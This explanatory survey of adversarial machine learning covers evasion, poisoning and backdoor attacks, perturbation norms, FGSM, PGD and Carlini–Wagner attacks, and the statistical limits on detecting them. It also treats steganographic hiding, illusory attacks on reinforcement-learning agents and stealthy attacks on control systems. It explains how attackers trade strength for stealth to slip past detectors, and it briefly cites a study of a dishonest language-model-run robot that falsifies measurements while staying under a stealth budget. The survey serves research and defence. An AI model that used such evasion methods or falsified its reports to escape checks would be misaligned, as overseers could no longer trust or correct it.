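# The trade-off between attack strength and detectability in adversarial machine learning

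## Attacks on learning systems and how their strength and detectability are measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. For example, a spam filter learns from past mail which messages to block. An attacker can make it fail by slipping messages into the mail it learns from, or by rewording a new message until it passes. Larger interference is usually more harmful but also easier to detect, and a defender who detects it can discard it. This trade-off between attack strength and detectability appears in work on images, text and training data, though its form varies and it is sometimes absent.

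### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by when they happen. An evasion attack happens after training, when the model is in use. The attacker alters an input but not the model, and an altered input that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. In one case, black and white stickers on a road sign cause an image classifier to misread it, though a person still recognizes the sign.

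In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, by adding or altering training data. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the poisoned messages were spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on them learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate messages.

A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the input, to trigger it.

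Where a defender can look for signs of an attack depends on the kind of attack. Evasion leaves traces in the inputs the system receives while running, whereas poisoning leaves them in the training set and perhaps in the finished model, which the defender can inspect before anyone relies on it.

### The size of a change

To a computer, a grey image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, usually written δ, which the attacker adds to the first. To compare perturbations, researchers need a single number for the size of δ, and the usual choice is a p-norm:

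‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of all the changes. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit the largest single change swamps the rest, so the L∞ norm is simply that largest change. People also speak of an L0 "norm", which counts the altered pixels. Take an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and three ways of changing it:

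| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (+0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Which of the three changes is largest depends on the norm. The first and second are the same size under L1, and the first and third are the same size under L2. The first is the largest under L0 and the smallest under L∞. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of a change under one of these norms, so an L∞ budget of 0.1 would allow the first change and forbid the other two.

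None of the norms is a good measure of how similar two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they built attacks for three of the norms and left the search for a better measure to others. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) reported doubts in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* about whether the norms are meaningful outside images, or even for images, but used them because nearly every attack does.

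Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using only a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the weights have average size m, the output moves by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the output moves by 0.2 for four pixels and by 39.2 for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. No pixel changes by more than 0.1 in either case, so the L∞ norm of the change stays the same while its effect on the output grows with the number of pixels.

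### What the attacker's algorithm optimises

Experiments on detection often use the same three attack algorithms. All three use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which some quantity changes as each pixel changes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses the gradient of the training loss J, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. For an image x with correct label y and a model with parameters θ, it takes a single step:

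x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, it made a simple classifier wrong on 99.9% of handwritten digits, and with ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network (a standard design for images) wrong on 87.15% of small colour photographs. Both were undefended models from 2014. A shift of a quarter of the brightness range is also noticeable, even if people can still read the digit. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an early software library for such attacks, states in its description of ε that a larger value makes a misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a human to detect.

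Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on the same problem with more patience. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation over the set S of allowed perturbations:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

PGD takes many small steps to increase the loss L. Whenever a step leaves S, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point in S. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attacker would do much better, and many later experiments treat PGD as close to the worst case for a given budget. This assumption is convenient, but it isn't a general rule. When Sheatsley and colleagues assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable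 parts, each attack's performance depended heavily on the kind of data, on the norm and the amount of computation they counted, and on whether the model had trained on adversarial examples.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most harm. CW fixes the harm, a particular wrong class t, and looks for the smallest change that achieves it:

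minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities. The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, so it is negative once the target class has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of the error relative to the distance, and the algorithm finds it by trial. The image never changes class if c is too small, while too large a value gives distance too little weight, so the result is farther from the original than necessary.

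The confidence margin κ sets how far the target class must lead its best rival before the search stops trying to widen the lead. Suppose the target class has a score of 7 and the best rival has 5, so that the difference, rival minus target, is −2. With κ = 0, ℓ has already reached its floor of 0, and only the distance term still affects the search, pulling the image back towards the original. The result is barely inside the wrong class. With κ = 10, ℓ is −2 and can still fall to −10, so the search continues until the target leads by 10, which ordinarily requires a larger change to the image. An attacker may still want such high-confidence examples, which Carlini and Wagner used to transfer attacks from an unprotected model to a protected one.

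### Measures of strength

"Strength" can refer to several different things. The budget ε limits what the attacker may do. The margin κ sets how decisively the attack must succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants. Where there is a detector, this rate depends heavily on whether an attempt must also evade it to count as a success. Damage is the harm to the system as a whole. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the attacker gains the accuracy that the model loses, so an attack that lowers accuracy from 95% to 80% is worth 15 points. For poisoning, the natural measure is the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training set.

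The budget and the number of samples describe what goes into an attack, while success and damage describe its results, and attacks with the same inputs can have very different results. If every weight in the earlier linear model with 784 pixels has size 0.5, an attacker who knows the weights can move the output by 39.2 by shifting each pixel by 0.1. Random noise that shifts each pixel by the same amount, but in a direction chosen by coin toss, moves the output by 0 on average and typically by about 1.4 in either direction. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm.

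### Measures of detectability

A detector normally gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold the defender picks. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested detectors trained on examples of attacks and found that catching 70% of attacks on small colour photographs meant also flagging 40% of the clean photographs. Detectors can be compared fairly by fixing the false positive rate, say at 1%, and measuring the share of attacks each one catches.

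The AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it also gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), one detector had an AUC of only 0.73 but caught 47% of the attacked images without a false alarm, which many defenders would find useful. Plain accuracy is a worse measure. Another detector in the same experiments, with an AUC of 0.50, classified 87% of images correctly while finding about 1% of the attacked ones, which is possible only when clean images greatly outnumber attacked ones.

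Both measures are specific to a particular detector. A statistical distance, such as the KL divergence, directly compares the distributions of attacked and clean data, so it bears on how well any detector could perform. Detectability by people is separate, and in practice researchers have to measure it by showing people images and asking them.

When the base rate of attacks is low, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 5%, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

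Few detectors can reach a very low false-alarm rate without a higher threshold, and a higher threshold lets more attacks pass. Vassilev and colleagues mention the need for very low rates of both false alarms and misses as a particular difficulty of anomaly detection in cybersecurity. The higher threshold directly helps the attacker, because an attack only has to look less suspicious than the oddest legitimate inputs that the defender must avoid flagging.

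### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can exploit that room depends on how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper defines three levels with respect to the detector:

- An attacker with no knowledge is unaware that there is a detector, and attacks the model as if it were unprotected.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but cannot see the trained detector itself. Such an attacker can build a similar one, attack that, and hope that the result carries over.
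- An attacker with full knowledge has the detector's parameters too, and can search for an input that fools model and detector at once.

The last two can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to evade the detector. A detector that misses even the unaware attacker is of little use, but catching that attacker is little evidence of security, because a real attacker may well read the paper that describes the defence.

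NIST uses similar terms, but they describe the attacker's knowledge of the whole system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries, and gray-box covers the cases in between. These terms do not quite match Carlini and Wagner's, whose attacker with "no knowledge" of the detector still has complete access to the model behind it and is therefore far from black-box in NIST's sense.

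### The dilemma

An attack that the defender catches and removes in time does no damage, however much it would have done otherwise. So the attacker does not want the strongest attack possible. The attacker wants the strongest one that still passes:

maximise damage(δ), subject to suspicion(x + δ) < threshold

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "attack strength vs. detectability dilemma". As a hypothetical example, suppose a small perturbation succeeds 40% of the time and the detector catches 5% of such attempts, a medium one succeeds 80% of the time and the detector catches 30%, and a large one succeeds 99% of the time and the detector catches 95%. If success and detection are independent, the shares of attempts that both succeed and evade detection are 38%, 56% and 5%. The medium perturbation is therefore the most effective against the defended model, while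 the large one, which is the strongest against an undefended model, almost always fails.

Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in its ordinary performance figures because the degradation is so large. But a defender who discovers the attack only once the model is in service has already suffered some of the harm, so many defences try to remove the bad data before training. For backdoors, the taxonomy describes "a trade-off between attack success and the detectability of malicious samples". Filters on training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it, and worse against stealthy attacks.

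Whether strength and detectability rise together depends on the measure of strength and the detector. Panebianco and colleagues gave four attacks the same L∞ budget of 0.1 and the same task of making a classifier mistake cats for dogs. For each attack, they trained a detector on the images' frequency patterns, meaning how much fine and coarse detail each image holds. The AUC was 0.96 against the Square Attack, which lays large squares over the picture, and 0.73 against SimBA-DCT, which perturbs mostly the coarse detail. It was 0.63 against SimBA, a relative of SimBA-DCT that changes pixels directly, and 0.50 against ECLIPSE, the researchers' own method, which smooths its changes. At the same budget, detection therefore ranged from near-certain to no better than guessing. Part of that spread may come from the choice of norm, since attacks of equal size in L∞ can differ greatly in L2. A different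 detector might also have ranked the attacks differently.

In a survey, 127 participants ranked the attacks differently from the automatic detector. SimBA-DCT was good at escaping their notice, although the detector had some success against it. Participants spotted SimBA more easily, while the detector mostly missed it.

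## Why larger changes are statistically easier to detect

ECLIPSE achieved an AUC of 0.50 against one detector, but a better detector might have caught the attack. Statistical theory gives limits on how well any detector can perform. These limits depend on how far the distribution of attacked data is from that of clean data, and larger changes usually increase that distance.

### Clean or attacked

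Much of this theory comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material such as photographs. The sender's problem resembles the attacker's, because a longer message needs more alterations, which an observer (traditionally a prison warden) may notice. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses. A defender who inspects a classifier's inputs faces the same kind of choice. Clean inputs come from a distribution P₀, and attacked inputs come from another distribution, P₁. A detector is any rule that divides the possible inputs into those it passes and those it flags.

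Such a rule can flag a clean input by mistake, with probability α (the false positive rate), or pass an attacked one, with probability β. According to the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the best rule flags an input x when the likelihood ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) exceeds a threshold. No other rule with the same α has a lower β. An input that is rare among clean data is therefore not evidence of an attack if it is equally rare among attacked data, because its ratio is 1, which favours neither hypothesis.

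The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of such a ratio:

KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σₓ P₀(x) · ln( P₀(x) / P₁(x) )

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It can also change when P₀ and P₁ trade places, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. No processing of the data can increase it. A detector's verdict is a form of processing, and from this Cachin derived a bound on the two errors:

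α · ln( α/(1−β) ) + (1−α) · ln( (1−α)/β ) ≤ KL(P₀‖P₁)

If the defender tolerates no false alarms, the bound becomes β ≥ e^(−KL). With a divergence of 0.5, any such detector misses at least 60.6% of attacks.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, used a version that is easier to read. For the best test, α + β equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between P₀ and P₁. That distance is at most √(KL/2), so

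α + β ≥ 1 − √(KL/2)

A detector that ignores its input and guesses has error rates α and β that sum to 1. If the divergence is 0.02, no detector can bring that sum below 0.9, so none can do much better than guessing.

### A worked example

Suppose clean inputs have 100 independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1, and a linear classifier gives each feature a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε in the direction that raises the classifier's score, the score rises by 10ε. Each shift adds ε²/2 to the KL divergence, for a total of 50ε².

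The logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out as

ln( P₁(x)/P₀(x) ) = 10ε · (score − average clean score) − 50ε²

The best possible detector therefore needs only the classifier's own score. On clean data this score has a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts it by 10ε. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one has mean 10ε and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(10ε/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

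| ε | Movement of the score | KL divergence | Best AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |

Doubling ε doubles the effect on the classifier and quadruples the divergence. At ε = 0.2, each feature moves by only a fifth of its usual spread, so no single feature looks suspicious. But the shifts add up for the detector as they do for the classifier, and together they are fairly conspicuous. A detector limited to a 1% false alarm rate still misses nearly two thirds of the strongest attacks.

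### Many inputs and the square-root law

When inputs are independent, their divergences add up. An attacker who alters n inputs in this way produces a total divergence of 50nε², and a defender who pools all n sees a separation of 10ε√n standard deviations. With ε = 0.05, the AUC rises from 0.64 for one input to 0.92 for 16, and above 0.999 for 100. To hold it at 0.64, the attacker has to shrink ε in proportion to 1/√n, which means 0.005 for 100 inputs. The combined movement of the scores is then 5 instead of 50. It still grows with n, but only like √n. (The calculation assumes that the defender knows the attacker altered either all n inputs or none, a cleaner choice than practical batch tests face.)

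Steganographers found the same pattern in the length of messages. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detection methods. At a fixed level of detectability, the amount of data that could be hidden grew roughly with the square root of the image's size. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proved this for imperfect hiding methods, assuming that the changes are independent and that the cover material is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each element depends only on the one before.

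Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for a radio transmitter whose signal must pass for background noise to a warden monitoring the channel. In n uses of the channel, the transmitter can send only on the order of √n bits. If it tries to send more, then as n grows either the warden detects it almost surely or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. The warden knows the signal's average power but not the secret code, so the transmission looks like slightly louder noise. For weak signals, the divergence grows as the square of the power, so the power must fall like 1/√n. The amplitude, which is the square root of the power, must therefore fall like 1/n^(1/4). This is slower than ε falls in the Gaussian example because the warden, unlike the defender there, doesn't know which way each value will move. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell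 and Zheng, 2015) derives the same square-root law by limiting the divergence itself. For channels with a finite set of symbols, the result requires that no mixture of other symbols produce the same output distribution as silence.

The square-root law has exceptions. If a sender can reproduce the cover distribution exactly, the divergence is zero however long the message is, and capacity grows in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advised taking the square-root results "with a pinch of salt" because several models of steganography allow this linear growth. The disagreement seems to be about which models are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributed one such exception to the sender's ability to rewrite the cover material, which works even when the warden knows the material's distribution.

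In experiments on large sets of photographs, the safe payload has also grown faster than the square-root law allows. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, report earlier measurements in which it grew like n^0.85 for up to 16,000 images. At that rate, 100 times as many images could carry about 50 times as much data, compared with 10 times under the square-root law. The explanation they cite is that some images barely change the detector's output even when full of hidden data, and the sender used its own detector to find them. The exponent generally fell when the sender and warden used different detectors. These figures describe trained detectors, which can miss changes that the ideal likelihood-ratio test could detect.

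An attacker who cannot find blind spots may still prefer a few large changes to many small ones. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) calculated how much damage a dishonest member of a team of robots run by language models could do by falsifying measurements within a fixed stealth budget. In its worked example, the largest possible lie did the most damage per unit of budget when the chance of verification was below about 0.89, while the smallest lies did the most damage above that threshold.

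### Illusory attacks on learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An attacker who controls its sensors can feed it false observations, and most such attacks limit only the size of each falsification. But a sequence can give itself away even when every frame is plausible, for example if a pendulum jumps from one position to another. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limited the divergence between whole sequences of observations and actions, as the agent sees them:

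minimise the agent's expected reward, subject to KL(P₀‖P₁) ≤ η

P₀ describes the sequences without an attack, and P₁ describes those with one. The paper writes the limit η as ε and calls an attack within this limit an ε-illusory attack. This ε is separate from the perturbation budget. When η = 0, the attack is "perfect", meaning that no test on what the agent observes can reveal it.

A one-step example in the paper shows how much damage an attacker gives up to stay perfectly hidden. The environment starts in a first state with probability 1/3 or a second with probability 2/3, and the agent picks one of two actions. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. The returns in the paper fit rewards of 2 for the right action in the first state, 1/2 for the right action in the second, and 0 for a wrong action. An attacker who ignores detection always reports the wrong state, which cuts the return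 to 0. But the agent then sees the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third, and would notice this over repeated runs. A perfectly hidden attacker lies every time in the first state but only half the time in the second. The agent then sees the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. It receives a reward only when the attacker tells the truth, so its expected return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage. When Franzmeyer and colleagues raised η gradually from zero, the attacker's gain rose until it matched that of the unrestricted attack.

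They also ran attacks in four simulated control tasks. The agent's detector, trained on clean runs, added up a suspicion score over each episode and flagged about 3% of clean episodes. The table gives the agent's average return and, in parentheses, the share of attacked episodes that the detector flagged. The attack in the third column is limited in size but not in divergence.

| Task | No attack | Size limit only | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
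|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the ε-illusory attack did almost as much damage as the conspicuous one. In the other three tasks, it did about two thirds to 70% as much. The perfect attack did 96% as much damage as the conspicuous one in CartPole but only 16% as much in Hopper. Its size budget was 1, five times that of the other two attacks, yet the detector flagged it no more often than clean episodes. The perfect attack showed the agent a false but physically consistent run that began from a mirror image of the true starting state, so the size of the change did not help a detector that saw only that run.

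Perturbation size mattered more for the ordinary attack. When its budget fell from 0.2 to 0.05, detection in Pendulum fell from 100% to 76%, and the agent's return recovered from −1,387 to −797. In HalfCheetah, the detector caught every attack at both budgets. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which studied attacks on agents in a power system, similarly found that evading detection severely restricts the budget and therefore the damage.

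The low detection rates for ε-illusory attacks are weaker evidence than the theory might suggest. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the divergence limit in each task to the sensitivity of the detector they were trying to evade. They also could not compute the divergence exactly in these tasks, so in training they used the squared distance between the observation shown and the one the agent would expect. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that learn to predict what their cameras will show, used an adapted version of the attack that likewise penalises distance from a predicted clean frame. An attack that follows the prediction too closely can be more regular than real data, which may be why the detector flagged none of the illusory episodes in HalfCheetah but 3.1% of the clean ones. A detector that also checked for too much regularity might catch some of the illusory episodes.

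Ten graduate-level students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those in which the system seemed different from an introductory clip. They marked 34% of the clean videos, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks and 81% of those with an attack that limited only the size of its changes. They also marked 83% of the videos with a simpler attack, which Franzmeyer and colleagues could run only in CartPole. The difference between the illusory attacks and the other two is large enough to be convincing. But the study is too small to show that illusory attacks look the same as clean runs. It had only ten participants, some clips were only ten frames long, and participants marked a third of the clean videos as different.

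### Trade-offs in control systems

Control engineers had already derived formulas for how much damage a given level of stealth allows. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, considered an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine. The controller estimates the machine's state with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a model of the machine with noisy sensor readings. It may use any detector it likes. If η limits the divergence per time step and the machine has N sensor outputs, the attack can raise the filter's prediction error by at most

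N · ( D(η/N) − 1 ), where D(x) = 2x + 1 + ln D(x) and D(x) ≥ 1

The error here is an average squared error, scaled by how far predictions normally miss. For one output, the limit is about 3.5 at η = 1, 0.21 at η = 0.01 and 0.02 at η = 0.0001. When η is small, the limit is roughly proportional to its square root, so making an attack a hundred times less detectable reduces the maximum damage only about tenfold. At η = 0, the attacker can do no damage. For a broad class of machines, Bai and colleagues constructed an attack that reaches the limit exactly. It makes the filter's prediction errors larger but keeps them random and independent over time. The only real-time information it needs is the command that the controller would have sent.

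This attacker can eventually be detected, because evidence builds up with every step whenever η is above zero. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) used a stricter definition, which requires every detector's α + β to stay at or above 1 − η however long the attack lasts.

An attack can run longer when evidence of it builds up more slowly. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) uses a known result on how long detection takes. If the defender accepts one false alarm every T steps on average, then for large T even the best detector needs about ln(T)/I steps to notice an attack, where I is the divergence per step. In the Gaussian example, with one false alarm per 10,000 inputs, the delay is roughly 74 inputs at ε = 0.05, 18 at ε = 0.1 and 5 at ε = 0.2. Halving the perturbation halves the damage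 per input but lets the attack run four times as long, so the total damage before detection doubles.

Russo and Proutiere argued that limiting the size of each change does not guarantee stealth, because such a limit ignores both the defender's method and the way the system evolves. They tested this on a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. One attacker had a limit on how much it could change each order, and another had a limit on I. Both reduced the warehouse's reward by similar amounts, but the best detector took about three times as long to notice the attacker with the limit on I. They also proved that, for linear systems, randomising the attack improves the attacker's combined score for damage and stealth. In a small simulation of such a system, giving damage more weight in the score made the attack both more damaging and easier to detect.

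### What the defender has to know

To run the likelihood-ratio test, a defender must know both P₀ and P₁. In the Gaussian example, this means knowing the classifier's weights and that the attacker will follow their signs. A defender who knows only the clean distribution might sum the squared features and look for unusually large totals. At ε = 0.2, that test has an AUC of about 0.58, compared with 0.92 for the likelihood-ratio test. So high divergence shows only that a sufficiently well-informed defender could detect the attack, although low divergence does make it hard for any defender to detect.

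*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) relaxed the assumption by giving the defender two sets of distributions, one containing the true clean distribution and the other the true attacked one. The closest pair across the two sets then determines how fast the errors can fall. A defender with only a vague idea of what clean data look like has a large clean set, which may include distributions close to some of the attacked ones.

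Nobody can write down P₀ for photographs or language. Cachin warned that the results are only as good as the model of real data. For example, if the model is random bits, an encrypted message that looks like random bits has zero divergence from it and counts as perfectly hidden, even though a prison warden would not let inmates exchange random bits.

### Damage and distance

A perfectly hidden attacker can do no damage in Bai and colleagues' model but most of the possible damage in Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step example, because the two measure damage differently. Bai and colleagues calculate damage from the sensor readings, which the detector also sees, so an attack that leaves the distribution of readings unchanged does no damage. In the one-step example, damage depends on whether the reported state matches the true state, which the agent never sees. The agent doesn't see its payoffs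 during the attack either; if it did, it would soon notice that they averaged 1/6 instead of 1.

Classifiers resemble the one-step example. Suppose half the pictures a classifier receives show cats and half show dogs, and an attacker replaces each cat picture with a real photograph of a dog and vice versa. The distribution of pictures stays the same, but a classifier that labels the replacements correctly is wrong about every original. That attack would need enormous changes to each picture, and in practice the attacker can make only small ones. Small changes can harm some models more than others even when the divergence, which depends only on the data, is the same.

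For example, a linear model might have a feature A with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, and a feature B with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 10. Shifting A by 1 moves the score by 1, with a divergence of 0.5. Shifting B by 0.1 also moves the score by 1. This change is ten times smaller in every norm, but its divergence is 50 because B has moved by ten standard deviations. If B's weight were 100, the same shift would move the score by 10, and the divergence would still be 50. Training does little to keep that weight small, since B hardly varies in clean data and so hardly affects the score. A defender who checks only the size of the change would probably miss this attack, though one who knows B's standard deviation would spot it at once.

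An attack's direction can also affect how detectable it is, even when the damage is the same. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) compared two constant false signals that had the same effect on a simulated control system and were nearly the same size, with L2 norms of 1.03 and 1.11. The carefully chosen signal exceeded the alarm threshold only briefly at the start, while the randomly chosen one stayed above it.

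*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) found that machines are more vulnerable to damaging but stealthy attacks if they move away from their set point faster when left uncontrolled. The attacker only has to keep the readings plausible while the machine's own instability causes the damage. With a good enough estimate of the machine's true state, the attacker can make the probability of staying undetected as close to 1 as desired.

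## Detectors that look for unusual images

Nobody can compute the likelihood ratio for photographs, so practical detectors use some property that clean images tend to share, such as how smoothly brightness varies. A single-input anomaly detector checks one image at a time for such a property. A stability test instead alters the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes, while a batch test combines evidence from many inputs.

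Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so researchers quote L∞ budgets as multiples of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to about 3% of the full range.

### Gradient energy

Most of a photograph consists of areas where neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, separated by edges. The ups and downs that FGSM adds look nearly random, so neighbours that used to match no longer do. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, turned this into a detector that needs no training and no access to the classifier. It computes one number:

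T(x) = (Gu)ᵀ P (Gu) / Σ xᵢⱼ²

The detector converts the image x to grey and copies its outermost pixels to form a border, which gives u. Multiplying u by G, a "mimetic" gradient operator, gives the rate at which brightness changes at each point. Mimetic operators are grid versions of the operators of calculus, and these are as accurate at the edge of the image as in the middle, so the edge does not set off the detector. The numerator of T is the sum of the squares of these rates, weighted by the matrix P. The denominator is the sum of the squared pixel values, so multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves T unchanged.

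A simplified version for a row of four pixels, without the border or the weights, shows why noise raises T. In the row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all differences between neighbours are zero, so T is zero. Adding (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) creates three differences of size 0.2. Their squares sum to 0.12 and the squared pixel values sum to 1.04, so T is 0.12/1.04, or about 0.115. Adding (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which is the same size in every Lp norm, creates only one such difference, so T is about 0.038.

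Corbino tested the detector on a photograph of peppers with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives T as a multiple of its value for the clean image. Higher-order operators use more neighbouring pixels and capture fine detail more accurately.

| Order of G | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.09 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 5.05 | 2.23 |

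A smooth wave with the same L∞ size as the attacks left T within 1% of its clean value, so T responds to how fine a pattern is, not to its L∞ size.

These figures are ratios for one photograph at one budget, so they don't give detection rates. A defender would set the threshold from a collection of clean images, and whether an image with doubled T exceeds it depends on how much T varies across that collection. Gravel has far more gradient energy than sky, so an attacked picture of the sky could easily score below a clean picture of gravel.

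Attacks with smaller budgets should be much harder for this detector to catch. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, its contribution to the numerator grows as ε², while the denominator hardly changes. Scaling down the second-order results on that assumption gives estimated increases in T of about 77% at 8/255, 19% at 4/255 and 5% at 2/255 for FGSM, and about 24%, 6% and 1.5% for PGD.

### Why PGD leaves less trace than FGSM

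Both attacks fooled SqueezeNet. After FGSM it labelled the peppers a doormat, and after PGD a maraca, with confidence close to 1. PGD was more effective but raised T much less.

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, even where the change contributes little. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255 and recalculated the direction at each step. If the best direction for a pixel reverses between steps, the pixel moves partway back and ends up changed by less than the full budget. On the same ε² assumption, FGSM would need a budget of about 9/255 to leave as faint a trace as PGD does at 16/255.

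In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) tested the PGD and FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. PGD fooled the classifier in 99.3% of attempts and FGSM in 95.1%. One detector, which analysed the frequencies in each image, missed 8.7% of the PGD images and 2.3% of the FGSM images. A second version missed none of either, so PGD's advantage in evading detection depended on the detector.

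Corbino notes that an attacker who deliberately minimises T can bring it close to its clean value, but the attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger L∞ budget. Corbino does not measure the size of either effect. An attacker who used a larger budget would make a bigger but smoother change. ECLIPSE also smooths its changes, but it escaped a frequency detector without any extra budget.

### Frequencies and neighbouring pixels

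A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from coarse to fine. The detector that Lorenz and colleagues used records the strength of each wave and passes the list to a simple classifier, which has been trained on clean and attacked examples to recognise strengths that suggest an attack. The detector can analyse the image itself or the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network computes from the image at intermediate layers.

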